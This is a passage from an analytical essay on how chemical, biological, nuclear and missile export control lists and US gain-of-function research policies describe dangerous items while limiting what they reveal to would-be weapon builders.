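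The Group has announced its more recent changes in less detail. In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) reported that participants had agreed to add items to the lists but did not name them. The precursor list dated 1 October included one new chemical, and Costanzi Research's table, last updated on 3 November, gave the chemical's use. If the Group meant to keep that use quiet, it did so for only about a month. In June 2026 the Australia Group again reported updates without specifying them, so readers have to compare versions of the lists to find out what changed.

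### The proposal for family entries

Naming chemicals one at a time leaves close relatives uncontrolled. Costanzi and colleagues illustrate this with Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 25 tons of a precursor that was not on the Australia Group's list. The precursor belonged to a family of ten chemicals that the treaty's Schedule 2 covers with a single entry. The Group had listed only one member of that family, in two forms. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to the unlisted chemical because it had trouble buying the listed one. If so, the list hindered the purchase of the chemical it named but still allowed Syria to buy a related one.

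They propose that the Group replace some individual entries with family entries like those in the treaty. The 2020 additions could serve as a trial. Of the 24 chemicals, 17 share a basic structure and differ only in the small groups attached to it. Four other combinations of these groups are missing from the list. Nobody had reported making them, so they had no registry numbers. A family entry would cover all four, along with many larger related chemicals.

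The trial would probably be a small burden on industry. Costanzi and colleagues, citing the handbook, say that the 17 chemicals have no significant commercial use and that laboratories mostly use small amounts for research. In the United States, the Bureau expected at most 25 extra licence applications a year from its entire 2020 rule, which also covered a virus and some laboratory equipment. A broader family would cover more research chemicals, though, and neither the handbook's claim nor the Bureau's estimate accounts for them.

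A family entry would hide which members governments thought worth naming, which the present list reveals. This would help little for the 2020 batch, whose 17 names have been public for six years, but more for chemicals the Group has not yet listed. A family entry could also reveal more than a flat list does. The proposal is to mirror the treaty's families, and if a precursor entry had the same blanks as an agent's entry, a reader comparing the two could see which part of the agent the precursor supplies, a link the present list leaves out. The drafters could avoid this by drawing the precursor family wider than the agent family, but the list would then control more harmless chemicals.

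The main objection to the proposal is practical, and Kelle raised the same one about the treaty's families. The treaty schedules are written for OPCW inspectors, who know chemistry, but the Australia Group's list also has to work for customs officers, who usually don't know chemistry and are under pressure to keep trade moving.

Costanzi and colleagues have therefore built a prototype of the kind of software that Kelle thought officials would need. An officer types in a chemical's name, its registry number or a line of text that encodes its structure. The program converts this into a structure, removes differences between variants of the same chemical, and compares the result with the structures on five sets of control lists, including the generic structures that define families. Within seconds it shows how many entries match on each list. The first entry in Schedule 1, one of the families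 it can check, covers more than two million chemicals.

The prototype is not ready for use at a customs post. It runs on commercial software designed for chemists, and its developers want later versions to have a simpler web page, check many items at once and pick out a chemical from a line that also mentions quantity and packaging. Each country would also have to adapt the program to its own law. More seriously, the software cannot convert some names and registry numbers. An officer who mistook a failed conversion for a clean result would let through the unfamiliar chemicals that family entries are meant to catch. A chemical that nobody has made before has no registry number to enter, so the officer would depend on the exporter to describe it accurately.

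The paper also calls for protecting the database from tampering and keeping searches confidential. A buyer could use an open version of the software to look for a useful related chemical that no list covers. But a chemist can already do this by reading the entries, so the software would mainly save time.

### Pathogens and toxins

A species name reveals much less than the name of a chemical precursor, because a systematic chemical name describes the compound's structure. "Yellow fever virus" is a complete entry in the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), and it contains no information about how to obtain, grow or spread the virus. The list, dated 27 March 2026, has 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi.

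Biologists change the names of organisms, so several entries also print an older name. A single species can also include both dangerous and fairly harmless strains, so the Group adds conditions. For example, the entry for avian influenza covers only highly pathogenic viruses, as defined by the World Organisation for Animal Health, the European Union or national regulators. Using existing definitions spares the Group from writing its own, but two countries may then differ on which viruses are covered.

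Other entries cover a whole genus, such as all the ebolaviruses. Like a chemical family, a genus can include members not yet discovered. Biologists decide which viruses belong, so the drafters do not have to describe what the members have in common.

Giving reasons for an entry reveals more than the name alone. A "warning list" of seven organisms follows the main entries, and a footnote to one of the seven explains that it occurs everywhere but that past biological warfare programmes acquired it. The footnote shows laboratories why they should be careful, but it also links the organism to a weapons history, which the ordinary entries avoid.

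Removing an entry also reveals information. Entry 27 in the virus list now reads "Item removed March 2026". The Group does not name the virus there, but readers can narrow it down from the alphabetical order and find the name in any older copy of the list. Footnotes give the old names of two discontinued toxin entries. Exporters need to know that they no longer have to apply for a licence, and the Group cannot tell them without making the removal public.

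### Genes described by what they do

A list of organism names does not cover a shipment that contains only part of an organism, such as a single gene. The Group therefore has a separate clause for genetically modified organisms and "genetic elements", a term that includes whole genomes, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and some killed organisms. The clause describes genes and DNA sequences by where they come from and, in some cases, what they can do, without naming the genes or printing the sequences.

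The Australia Group lists cover any gene specific to a listed virus, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. They cover a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if it is a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, or if it could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". They also cover genes for the listed toxins or their subunits.

Suppose a laboratory wants to send a colleague abroad a plasmid with one gene from a listed bacterium. It must first decide whether the gene is specific to that bacterium, but the clause does not say how much the gene must differ from those in unlisted relatives. It must then judge the hazard. Under a technical note, a gene enhances pathogenicity if inserting it is likely to make the recipient organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death. The note gives nine kinds of change as examples, including changes in virulence and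 host range. The laboratory must therefore predict what an attacker could do with the gene, and biologists may honestly disagree about that. If nobody knows what the gene does, the question may have no answer. Companies that screen DNA orders have to make similar judgements.

The nine examples are probably the most informative part of the clause for hostile readers, because they amount to a list of aims for making an organism more dangerous. But the aims are general, and the clause does not connect any of them with a gene or a method.

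The wording about killed organisms affects routine diagnostic work. It covers inactivated organisms if someone can recover fragments of DNA or RNA from them. The fragments count as "recoverable" if the preparation is intended or known to make them easier to isolate, copy, detect or identify. Diagnostic laboratories often prepare killed samples for this purpose so they can check that their tests work.

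Defence Export Controls' *Permit for the Export of Goods* (2026) shows how far the clause can reach. The Australian regulator issued this 43-page permit on 15 May 2026 for materials from the Australian Centre for Disease Preparedness, an animal-disease laboratory. Under the code for genetic elements, the permit includes diagnostic kits and 0.01-litre quantities of inactivated serum. One line covers both highly pathogenic and uncharacterised avian influenza viruses, although the Group lists only the highly pathogenic kind. Presumably the laboratory or the regulator chose to include doubtful samples rather than risk an unlicensed export. The permit does not show how long the application took or whether it delayed any work.

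The Group has made the clause more precise in one place. For certain strains of *E. coli* that produce Shiga toxin, a note exempts all genetic material except the parts that code for the toxin or its subunits. Laboratories can apply this exemption without guessing at an attacker's plans, and it reveals nothing new because the toxin is already in the name of the entry. Similar notes for other bacteria would save laboratories much work, but they could reveal more. If the Group exempted an organism's harmless genes one by one, readers could find the dangerous ones among the rest.

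## Naming equipment by performance and design: the nuclear lists

The nuclear lists identify equipment either by the purpose it was designed for or by how well it performs. A lathe or a pump has no registry number or Latin name to list it by, and a drawing of one machine would not cover another that looks different but does the same job.

### Two committees and three lists

The oldest list comes from the Zangger Committee, which supplier countries formed to interpret Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under that article, members of the treaty may supply certain equipment and material to countries without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. The article covers equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (plutonium and certain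 kinds of uranium), but the treaty does not define the quoted phrase.

According to the Zangger Committee's (2005) working paper for a treaty conference, 15 states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They also wanted to keep competition fair, since a supplier that read the phrase narrowly could win orders from one that read it broadly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the safeguards, published the resulting list in September 1974. It is called the Trigger List because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards.

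The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a response to India's nuclear test of May 1974. Alec Baer, a Swiss official who once chaired the group, tells its history in *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls*, a collection of papers from a 1999 meeting. Seven suppliers first met in London in April 1975, so secretly that nobody took minutes, but the *New York Times* was writing about them by June. The group drew up its own Trigger List, then held no meetings between 1977 and 1991. Fritz Schmidt, an Austrian official who chaired the Zangger Committee, explains in the same collection that the group relied on his committee to keep the technical text up to date. By 1999 the group's Trigger List and the committee's were almost identical.

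The third list, the Dual-Use List, dates from 1992. The Gulf War had exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by controlling goods made mainly for ordinary industry. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material and Related Technology*, the test is whether an item could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards.

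### A purpose instead of a design

The phrase "especially designed or prepared", like "specially designed for military use", still applies when equipment is redesigned and gives a weapon-builder no technical details. The word "prepared" presumably extends the phrase to ordinary goods later adapted for nuclear work.

Some entries add a function or a location. The European Commission (2016) reprints the entry for nuclear reactors in an EU regulation. Under its note, a reactor includes the items inside the reactor vessel or attached directly to it, the equipment that controls the power level in the core, and the components that normally contain, touch or control the main coolant. The note gives no dimensions or materials, and an inspector in a reactor building could apply most of it by looking.

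The same inspector would find it harder to classify a pump in a crate. This may be why Britain wanted a short list when suppliers drew up the first one. According to an online archive's summary of a Foreign Office file, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), the list included easily identified components that a reactor could not run without and left out items such as coolant pumps. However, Schmidt's copy of the 1974 list includes coolant pumps, so the summary may describe an earlier draft. The committee revised the pump entry 20 years later.

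Foreign officials also have to understand the wording. Before a British company exports a Trigger List item, the UK government may ask the recipient's government for assurances about its use. According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology*, these requests normally describe the items in the Trigger List's terms. The recipient government sometimes has to ask what those terms mean, which suggests that wording vague enough to publish safely can be too vague for the officials who rely on it.

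### The equipment nobody had designed for nuclear use

More seriously, the phrase doesn't cover ordinary goods that work in a nuclear plant without adaptation. In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was buying standard industrial electrical equipment, piece by piece, for a secret plant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.) Nobody had designed this equipment especially for enrichment, so the Trigger List did not cover it.

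Suppliers had known about the gap. A British telegram, summarised in *Pages 41-42 from FCO 37/2114* (2023), acknowledged that many standard industrial and scientific items could be useful in nuclear plants. The drafters had left these items off the list partly because of their many other uses.

Britain imposed its own licence requirement and asked other suppliers to do the same. The United States supported Britain and, in November 1978, separately urged 12 governments to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan. Diplomatic cables published in the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) show mixed replies to the American request. Sweden worried about how to control exports that were not on the list, and a West German diplomat thought his country's controls were already more than adequate. By the archive's account, Britain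 itself acted too late to stop at least one shipment.

The British government announced the new requirement in its trade department's journal because exporters had to know about it. Any reader could see that officials had begun to worry about a common industrial product. The announcement probably gave Pakistan's buyers little technical help, since they were already ordering equipment to particular specifications, but it revealed that Britain had noticed their orders. A country just starting a programme could have learned more from the announcement.

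### From one line to a detailed annex

The 1974 list had a single line on enrichment, which covered equipment, other than analytical instruments, especially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes. Schmidt says parts of the early list were rough and referred only to complete facilities, which members thought would be enough to hinder secret programmes. But Pakistan was buying components, which those parts of the list did not cover.

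Rather than try to amend the treaty, British officials drafted a letter proposing that each Zangger Committee member reinterpret the existing paragraph so that suppliers could halt exports of critical centrifuge components, according to *Pages 132-136 from FCO 151_47* (2023). This was possible because the detail sits in an annex that "clarifies" the general entries. On its website, the Zangger Committee calls the items in the Trigger List "illustrative examples", so an item can fall within the general phrase even if the list does not name it. The examples in the chemical weapons schedules work the same way.

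The committee had published eight rounds of clarification by 2005. They cover enrichment, reprocessing (recovering plutonium from used fuel), heavy water (which some reactors need) and conversion (changing uranium from one chemical form to another).

| Published | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Heavy water, enrichment | Added heavy-water plants and equipment, and a few enrichment items |
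| February 1984 | Centrifuge enrichment | Added detail |
| August 1985 | Reprocessing | Added similar detail |
| February 1990 | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | Identified items of equipment |
| May 1992 | Heavy water | Added specific items |
| April 1994 | Enrichment, coolant pumps | Updated the old text, added detailed lists for several other enrichment methods and revised the pump entry |
| May 1996 | Reactors, reactor materials, fuel fabrication, heavy water | Updated parts and added detailed equipment |
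| March 2000 | Conversion | Added a new section, partly from the reprocessing entry |

Schmidt and NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)* date the first round to November 1977, presumably because members agreed on it a year before it appeared. NTI records further amendments in 2020 and 2023.

In its paper, the committee attributed the 1984 change to a decade of progress in centrifuge technology. British diplomats had a more specific reason for wanting more detail. *Pages 55-56 from FCO 151_47* (2023) summarises a briefing for one of their meetings, which recommended opening with the origin of the exercise, Pakistan's construction of a secret centrifuge plant. Technical progress may well have mattered too, but the public explanation leaves out that the entry grew out of one country's purchases. The omission did not hurt exporters, who only needed to know what the entry covered.

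Britain approached other suppliers in November 1978, but the centrifuge clarification was not published until more than five years later. In the meantime, the public list covered centrifuge components only with the general phrase.

### How officials weighed detail against disclosure

The clearest evidence that officials accepted less complete lists to protect a design comes from a 1978 British file, summarised in *Pages 42-50 from FCO 96959* (2023). The file contains two lists of materials and components for centrifuges and enrichment plants, from which officials had excluded certain items to protect sensitive information about centrifuge designs. The summary doesn't name those items or explain whether officials controlled them in some other way.

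A year later, the United States sent London a list of centrifuge items it planned to bring under export control, and the Foreign Office checked it for the same risk. A technical group from several British departments considered the list, and according to *Page 19 from FCO 96949* (2023), the Foreign Office replied that it revealed nothing sensitive and could go to other governments. Officials therefore did not treat every list of components as dangerous.

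Both cases concern working papers that governments exchanged, and neither shows how the drafters chose the wording of the published annex. Since the annex only gives examples, the drafters could have left out the most revealing components and relied on the general phrase to cover them. A company that made such a component would then have had to recognise, without help from the list, that it was covered.

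Much of the secrecy in the British files had diplomatic reasons unrelated to centrifuge designs. *Pages 34-35 from FCO 96_1386* (2023) summarises a letter whose writer preferred the Zangger Committee to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the committee's regular meetings in Vienna attracted less publicity. He wanted to settle the proposal in advance with interested countries and then persuade the rest to accept it unchanged. He also worried about how the public would see the reinterpretation. These reasons would apply even if the text contained no technical information.

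Professor Zangger also wanted the countries concerned with centrifuge enrichment to agree on a list before the whole committee discussed it, according to *Page 32 from FCO 96_1386* (2023). Schmidt says the committee normally works this way. To save the other members' time, countries that hold a technology negotiate its entry among themselves and bring only the result to the full membership. This also keeps detailed technical arguments among governments that already know the details, though Schmidt does not claim this as an aim.

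By 1999 Baer thought the lists had become too detailed for the officials who used them. He warned that they were "slowly approaching the limits of practicability", which made it more likely that something would get past the controls. Old entries had to stay, because a weapon-builder might choose an outdated, slower and more expensive method if it was good enough. Responsibility in his country was also moving to trade officials who knew less about nuclear technology. Neither he nor Schmidt discusses whether the added detail had helped anyone build a weapon.

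### What a performance threshold reveals

A purpose phrase is of little use for goods on the Dual-Use List, because makers usually designed them for ordinary industry. Drafters instead set a threshold, a measured value at or above which an item needs a licence. The value they choose can reveal what a weapon requires.

Suppose a type of machine is rated for performance from 1 to 100, and a weapons programme needs one rated at least 60. Manufacturers sell 1,000 of them a year to civil customers, with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 80.

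If the drafters set the threshold at 60, about 250 civil sales a year need a licence, and a reader who assumes the threshold matches the programme's requirement learns exactly what that requirement is. A threshold of 40 conceals the requirement but doubles the licences needed to 500. At 70, only 125 sales need a licence, but each year another 125 machines that would serve the programme are exported without one.

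The low threshold conceals the requirement only if readers can't work out the margin. If drafters always subtracted 20, a reader would simply add 20 back. Suppose instead that readers know the margin lies somewhere between 0 and 30. A published value of 40 then leaves 31 possible requirements, from 40 to 70, out of the original 100. In the bits used earlier for the Novichok families, the reader gains

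log₂(100 ÷ 31) ≈ 1.7 bits

compared with log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits when the threshold equals the requirement. Most of the secret survives, at the price of 250 extra licences a year.

The burden a margin places on civil buyers depends on how far civil and military needs overlap. If almost no civil customer wanted a machine above 50, the drafters could set the threshold at 52 and hide the requirement while restricting very few civil sales. The threshold would then mostly reflect the civil market. Where industry routinely buys machines as good as the ones a weapon needs, any margin will restrict many civil sales.

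A margin hides the exact value, but the list still shows which property the drafters chose to measure. For obscure equipment, knowing which property officials care about may be more useful than knowing the value. Drafters could measure a proxy instead, as some AI rules do with computing power, but a poor proxy covers the wrong goods.

The best-known threshold of this kind comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, the arrangement behind the missile entries on the British list. Its strictest controls apply to complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. By the usual account, the negotiators chose 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest range that would matter strategically in a small region. They therefore set the threshold at or near the performance a nuclear missile actually requires.

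They probably gave away little. Range and payload obviously matter in a missile, and anyone with a map can work out which distances are strategically important. The weight is more informative, but historians had already published the weights of early warheads. Halving the range and payload would have concealed the reasoning better, but it would also have brought in more research rockets and short-range battlefield weapons. Doubling both would have left many usable missiles outside the strictest controls.

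Manufacturers can also build to a published limit. Russia has advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both limits. Since a missile can usually fly further with a lighter load, the regime tells licensing officials to consider whether a user could trade off range and payload. In the early 1990s, its members began to worry about chemical and biological warheads, which can weigh less than nuclear ones, and added less strict controls for rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with any payload. Two levels of control let drafters cover more goods without applying the strictest controls to all of them.

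Buyers of industrial equipment can try to avoid a threshold by ordering a machine in pieces. The Dual-Use List has a general note against this, but in the South African government's copy the members promise only to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts". A precise definition would help exporters, but buyers could also use it to learn how far they had to take a machine apart.

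A low threshold does less harm to trade when officials approve nearly every application, though exporters still face paperwork and delays. Baer reports that suppliers refused less than 1% of export requests on average, and less than 5% in Britain. Licensing officers can also consider things that the list leaves out. At the same seminar, Richard Stratford, drawing on experience of American licensing, said that after officials have "checked the boxes" they still ask whether they trust the buyer, and he called these judgements subjective. Drafters can therefore leave the hardest questions to people who see the buyer's name and the stated use.

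### Whether buyers used the lists for shopping

Critics could call a detailed control list a shopping list for weapon-builders. The Trigger List is more open to this criticism than the chemical lists because it groups equipment by type of plant. The April 1994 clarification, for instance, listed equipment separately for each of several enrichment methods. This grouping comes close to Bostrom's template hazard, in which a published model shows others how to organise their work.

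Sorting the items differently only partly solves the problem. The UK government's 2025 list scatters many nuclear dual-use goods among other industrial products, but anyone can find them by looking for the code letter N in the margin.

The two best-known cases don't support the charge, because in both the buying began before there was a detailed list to consult. Pakistan was already ordering components in 1978, when the public list had little more than a general line on enrichment. According to the National Security Archive, A. Q. Khan, later the central figure in Pakistan's programme, had stolen enrichment technology from the Netherlands. That technology was a far better guide than any control list. Suppliers wrote the Dual-Use List in response to Iraq's purchases.

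A later buyer could still have learned from lists written this way. At the 1990 treaty conference, the committee responsible for safeguards recommended reviewing the Trigger List to account for "changes in procurement practices". A list updated to cover what earlier buyers sought becomes a partial record of what their programmes needed, with official confirmation that the items mattered. This would help a government with money but few specialists more than one with experienced engineers, who would already know most of it.

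There is little evidence that anyone used the lists in this way. No such case appears in the seminar papers of Baer and Schmidt, who between them followed the lists for decades, or in the summaries of the British files. An order that copied the wording of an entry would also be hard to interpret, because honest exporters and governments use the same wording in their paperwork.

Buyers may also read a list to find out what it leaves out. Pakistan may have bought unlisted equipment for this reason, but it may equally have ordered whatever the plant needed without looking at the list. Extra detail might reduce this problem by leaving fewer useful goods uncovered, but it would not answer the shopping-list charge.

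Much of the Trigger List also covers equipment that the nuclear industry ordinarily uses. The same 1990 committee noted that the listed items are essential for peaceful nuclear energy programmes. An engineer can learn from textbooks that a reactor needs control rods and coolant pumps, so naming them reveals almost nothing new. Naming the specialised enrichment equipment added later is riskier, because the open literature on it may be less complete.

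### Controlling know-how without describing it

A country that cannot buy a machine may try to buy the drawings or hire someone to explain them. The lists use the term "technology" for the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether it comes as documents or personal instruction.

The Dual-Use List controlled technology from the start, but Baer records that the Trigger List did so only from 1995. Before then, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines called for particular caution in transferring technology for the more sensitive types of plant. According to Schmidt, they also required the recipient to place any plant it built with the supplied know-how under safeguards.

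Drafters define controlled know-how by referring to the goods it relates to, so they do not have to describe the drawings or methods involved. BXA, the agency that then ran American export controls, explained that technology "directly associated" with a Dual-Use List item receives the same scrutiny as the item itself. Permission to export a machine normally also covers the minimum information the customer needs to install, run and repair it.

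For most dual-use goods, the British list controls only "required" technology, meaning the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or extending the controlled performance. For the rugged computer in entry 4A001.a.1, instructions for keeping its circuits working above 85 °C would need a licence, but instructions for attaching an ordinary keyboard would not. Readers learn which result the government cares about, but not how to achieve it.

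This works well for the drafter but less well for the exporter, who has to decide which pages of a manual are responsible for the performance. An engineer who knows the machine may find that easy, but a shipping clerk or university administrator probably won't. The government could help by naming the crucial techniques, but it would have to keep the names secret, because a public list of them would come much closer to a recipe.

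The British list exempts technology "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on its further distribution. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a textbook qualifies. The list also exempts basic scientific research if its main aim is new knowledge rather than a practical result.

Public-domain information is exempt because a licence cannot take back what anyone can already obtain. The exemption also means that the government doesn't have to say which published works are dangerous. If officials wanted to control a particular textbook, they would have to name it, and many readers would then look it up.

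However, the exemption treats all published information alike. A dangerous report on an open website is as exempt as a school textbook, although secrecy or terrorism laws may still apply to it. The definition also covers only information that has already been made available, so a researcher may need a licence to email an unpublished manuscript to a colleague abroad, but nobody would need one to send the same text after publication. It is less clear how the exemption applies to someone who gathers scattered public facts into a working guide, because the selection and order may be new and may be what a weapon-builder lacked.

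## Naming effects instead of things

The nerve agent that poisoned Navalny was a chemical weapon even though no schedule listed it, because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Under Article II, reprinted by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

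The older Biological Weapons Convention has a similar formula. The U.S. Government's article-by-article analysis of the chemical treaty summarises the biological ban as covering microbes and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Although the chemical treaty's test is the holder's intent rather than the stock's justification, both tests probably depend in practice on whether the holder can explain the stock.

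### A ban that names nothing

A hostile reader learns nothing technical from either wording, since neither mentions a particular substance, structure or dose. Both also cover a new poison as soon as someone makes it, so a chemist cannot evade them by altering a molecule.

However, an inspector can't tell from the criterion what to count. Suppose a waterworks disinfects a town's supply with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War but which no schedule lists. The treaty sets no threshold between an ordinary stock, such as two months' supply, and a suspicious one, such as ten years' supply, and the inspector can't see what the manager intends. For scheduled chemicals, by contrast, the treaty sets amounts above which a site must declare its activities, and an inspector can compare the declaration with the stock on site.

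Lawyers can also disagree about which chemicals the criterion covers. The treaty defines riot control agents such as tear gas separately, and another clause bans them as a method of warfare, so some people doubted whether the general rule applied to them. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argued that it does, because every riot control agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical. On their reading, police may keep tear gas for crowd control, but the canisters become chemical weapons if the holder intends them for a prohibited purpose or has far more than policing requires.

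The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules and no inspectorate, so its members have much less help in judging purposes. Kelle mentions a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, which Russia accused of breaking the treaty. The laboratory hosted a confidence-building visit in 2018, and Kelle suggests that similar visits might help with suspicions about new chemical agents. Visitors can see what a laboratory does and judge whether its explanation is believable, but a visit cannot give them a simple count.

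Kelle also recommended that members of the chemical treaty reaffirm the criterion and clarify that it covers more than the use of chemicals in wars between states. The negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of such wars, but the poisoners in Salisbury were trying to kill one man. A small quantity is enough for an assassination, so the amount in a laboratory is weak evidence of whether its owner plans one.

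### Catch-all export controls

Export law applies a version of the purpose test through catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods that someone may want for a weapon. Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that a shipment may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that carry them. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also extend the controls to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

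Such a control would have suited Pakistan's purchases of ordinary electrical equipment in 1978. British officials could have written privately to the manufacturers instead of publicly announcing a licence requirement. A letter may identify the worrying item as clearly as a list entry, but only the company that receives it is told. The buyer may still guess when the order is delayed.

Under catch-all controls, exporters cannot look up in a catalogue whether an item needs a licence. The same pump may need one for one customer but not for another, and a company that knows little about its customers may never realise that a sale requires a licence. A customs officer inspecting a crate of unlisted pumps has even less information to judge by, unless the buyer's name or the stated use raises suspicion. These controls therefore work best when officials have intelligence about buyers, which a small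 country may lack.

### Experiments of concern

Lists of dangerous biological research name the result of an experiment and leave out how to achieve it. The American lists are modeled on *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a US National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee identified seven types of experiment that called for review. According to the Federation of American Scientists' training text *Module 1.0*, the first is work that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The entry doesn't specify a vaccine, an organism or a technique.

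The committee wanted local biosafety committees and a new national advisory board to share the reviewing. It also insisted that reviewers apply the criteria case by case and revise them with experience, because a broad description of alarming research can also cover a good deal of ordinary research. Most experiments on dangerous microbes are meant to find out what makes them dangerous.

The US government later used a similar set of results in its own rules, but changed which organisms they applied to. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criteria since 2012.

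| Policy | Organisms and toxins | Results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents | Seven outcomes | Oversight |
| 2017 | Pathogens likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease | Greater ability to spread or cause disease | Oversight |
| May 2024 | Over 100 agents, with a separate category for pandemic pathogens | Nine outcomes, with separate criteria for pandemic pathogens | Oversight |
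| July 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Ban on federal funding |

The 2012 policy combined a list of seven effects with a list of 15 agents. A laboratory could check the agents first, and if it worked with none of them, it didn't have to predict the effects of its experiments. But naming the agents revealed more, because it linked them to the seven effects, making 105 combinations that officials thought worth reviewing. The 2026 policy lists the seven effects without the 15 agents, although other public lists still show which pathogens worry the government.

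The 2024 policy expanded the list of names but kept the same basic method. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it covered more experiments than before but fewer than a 2023 proposal would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" and graded it A minus.

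The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. The administration published it eight days later, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

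The new policy, which its drafters describe as a move from lists to risk, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work with a biological agent falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, defeating an immunisation and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency may fund it.

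The drafters still named mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Presumably the drafters feared that readers would not realise that a phrase about making an existing agent more harmful covered them. The footnote makes this clear, but it also points readers to a particular idea. The added risk is probably small, since scientists had already published warnings about mirror life.

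The policy's definition of negative consequences for society also includes information hazards, so an experiment could be too dangerous because of what people could learn from its results, even if the microbe never left the laboratory. A researcher may therefore have to judge the risk of publishing a result before obtaining it.

### Whether the list shows attackers what to try

Critics can object that a list of dangerous results suggests what to try. It gathers several ways to make a microbe more dangerous and adds the government's confirmation that each one matters. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The list could also serve as a rough set of goals for a weapons programme.

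Defenders can reply that the results are obvious, since anyone who wanted to misuse a microbe would quickly think of making it resist treatment, and that the methods are hard. Godbold and colleagues provide some support for the claim about methods. They report that scientists cannot yet tell from a new virus's genome whether it could cause a pandemic, and that predicting how a gene contributes to disease requires experiments involving a host. If specialists with the full genome cannot predict how a virus will behave, a sentence that only names a desired result is unlikely to help an amateur much.

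The reply is less convincing when the reader is skilled and may lack only a promising goal. It is also more convincing for some results than for others, and an official list presents the less obvious results as prominently as the obvious ones. Repeating the categories in the National Academies' list probably adds little risk, because the list has been public since 2004, but naming a new category could add more.

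The reply also depends on the methods remaining hard. If software made the laboratory work much easier to plan, a list of goals would become more useful to an attacker, even with the same wording. The 2026 policy generally leaves purely computational research outside its ban, but it requires the White House science office to set up a group to monitor developments involving both biology and artificial intelligence.

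### Predicting the result of an experiment

The seven outcomes have been hard to apply. While agencies waited for the new policy, they had to decide which existing projects the 2025 order covered. The government paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Scientists doubted that the tuberculosis research posed the kind of danger the order was meant to prevent, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

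A commentary in Science-Based Medicine describes a more basic mistake. Biologists often make bacteria resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin so that they can pick out the ones they have modified. Antibiotics that doctors use still kill these bacteria, but according to the commentary, NIH classed the work as dangerous because the bacteria had gained a function. The order's wording should have helped officials avoid this, since the relevant outcome is resistance to treatments that are useful in medicine or agriculture. The officials seem to have paid more attention to the label "gain of function" than to that outcome.

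Godbold and colleagues tested how well the label "gain of function" identifies dangerous research. They found 20,099 papers with the phrase in the title or abstract, and more than 73% concerned mutations in human genes and did not mention a microbe. Software and human reviewers narrowed the 20,099 papers to 145 that appeared to meet the government's criteria, 86 of which reported experiments. The team set aside 47 experimental papers on drug resistance and judged that only 15 of the remaining 39 involved dangerous gain-of-function research.

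The label also misses relevant work. The team found 62 papers in which a gene gave a different microbe a new ability related to causing disease, but only a dozen used the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract. An official who searched for the phrase would get thousands of harmless papers and miss most of these 62. Judging research by its effects avoids this problem, but someone who understands the biology has to read each proposal.

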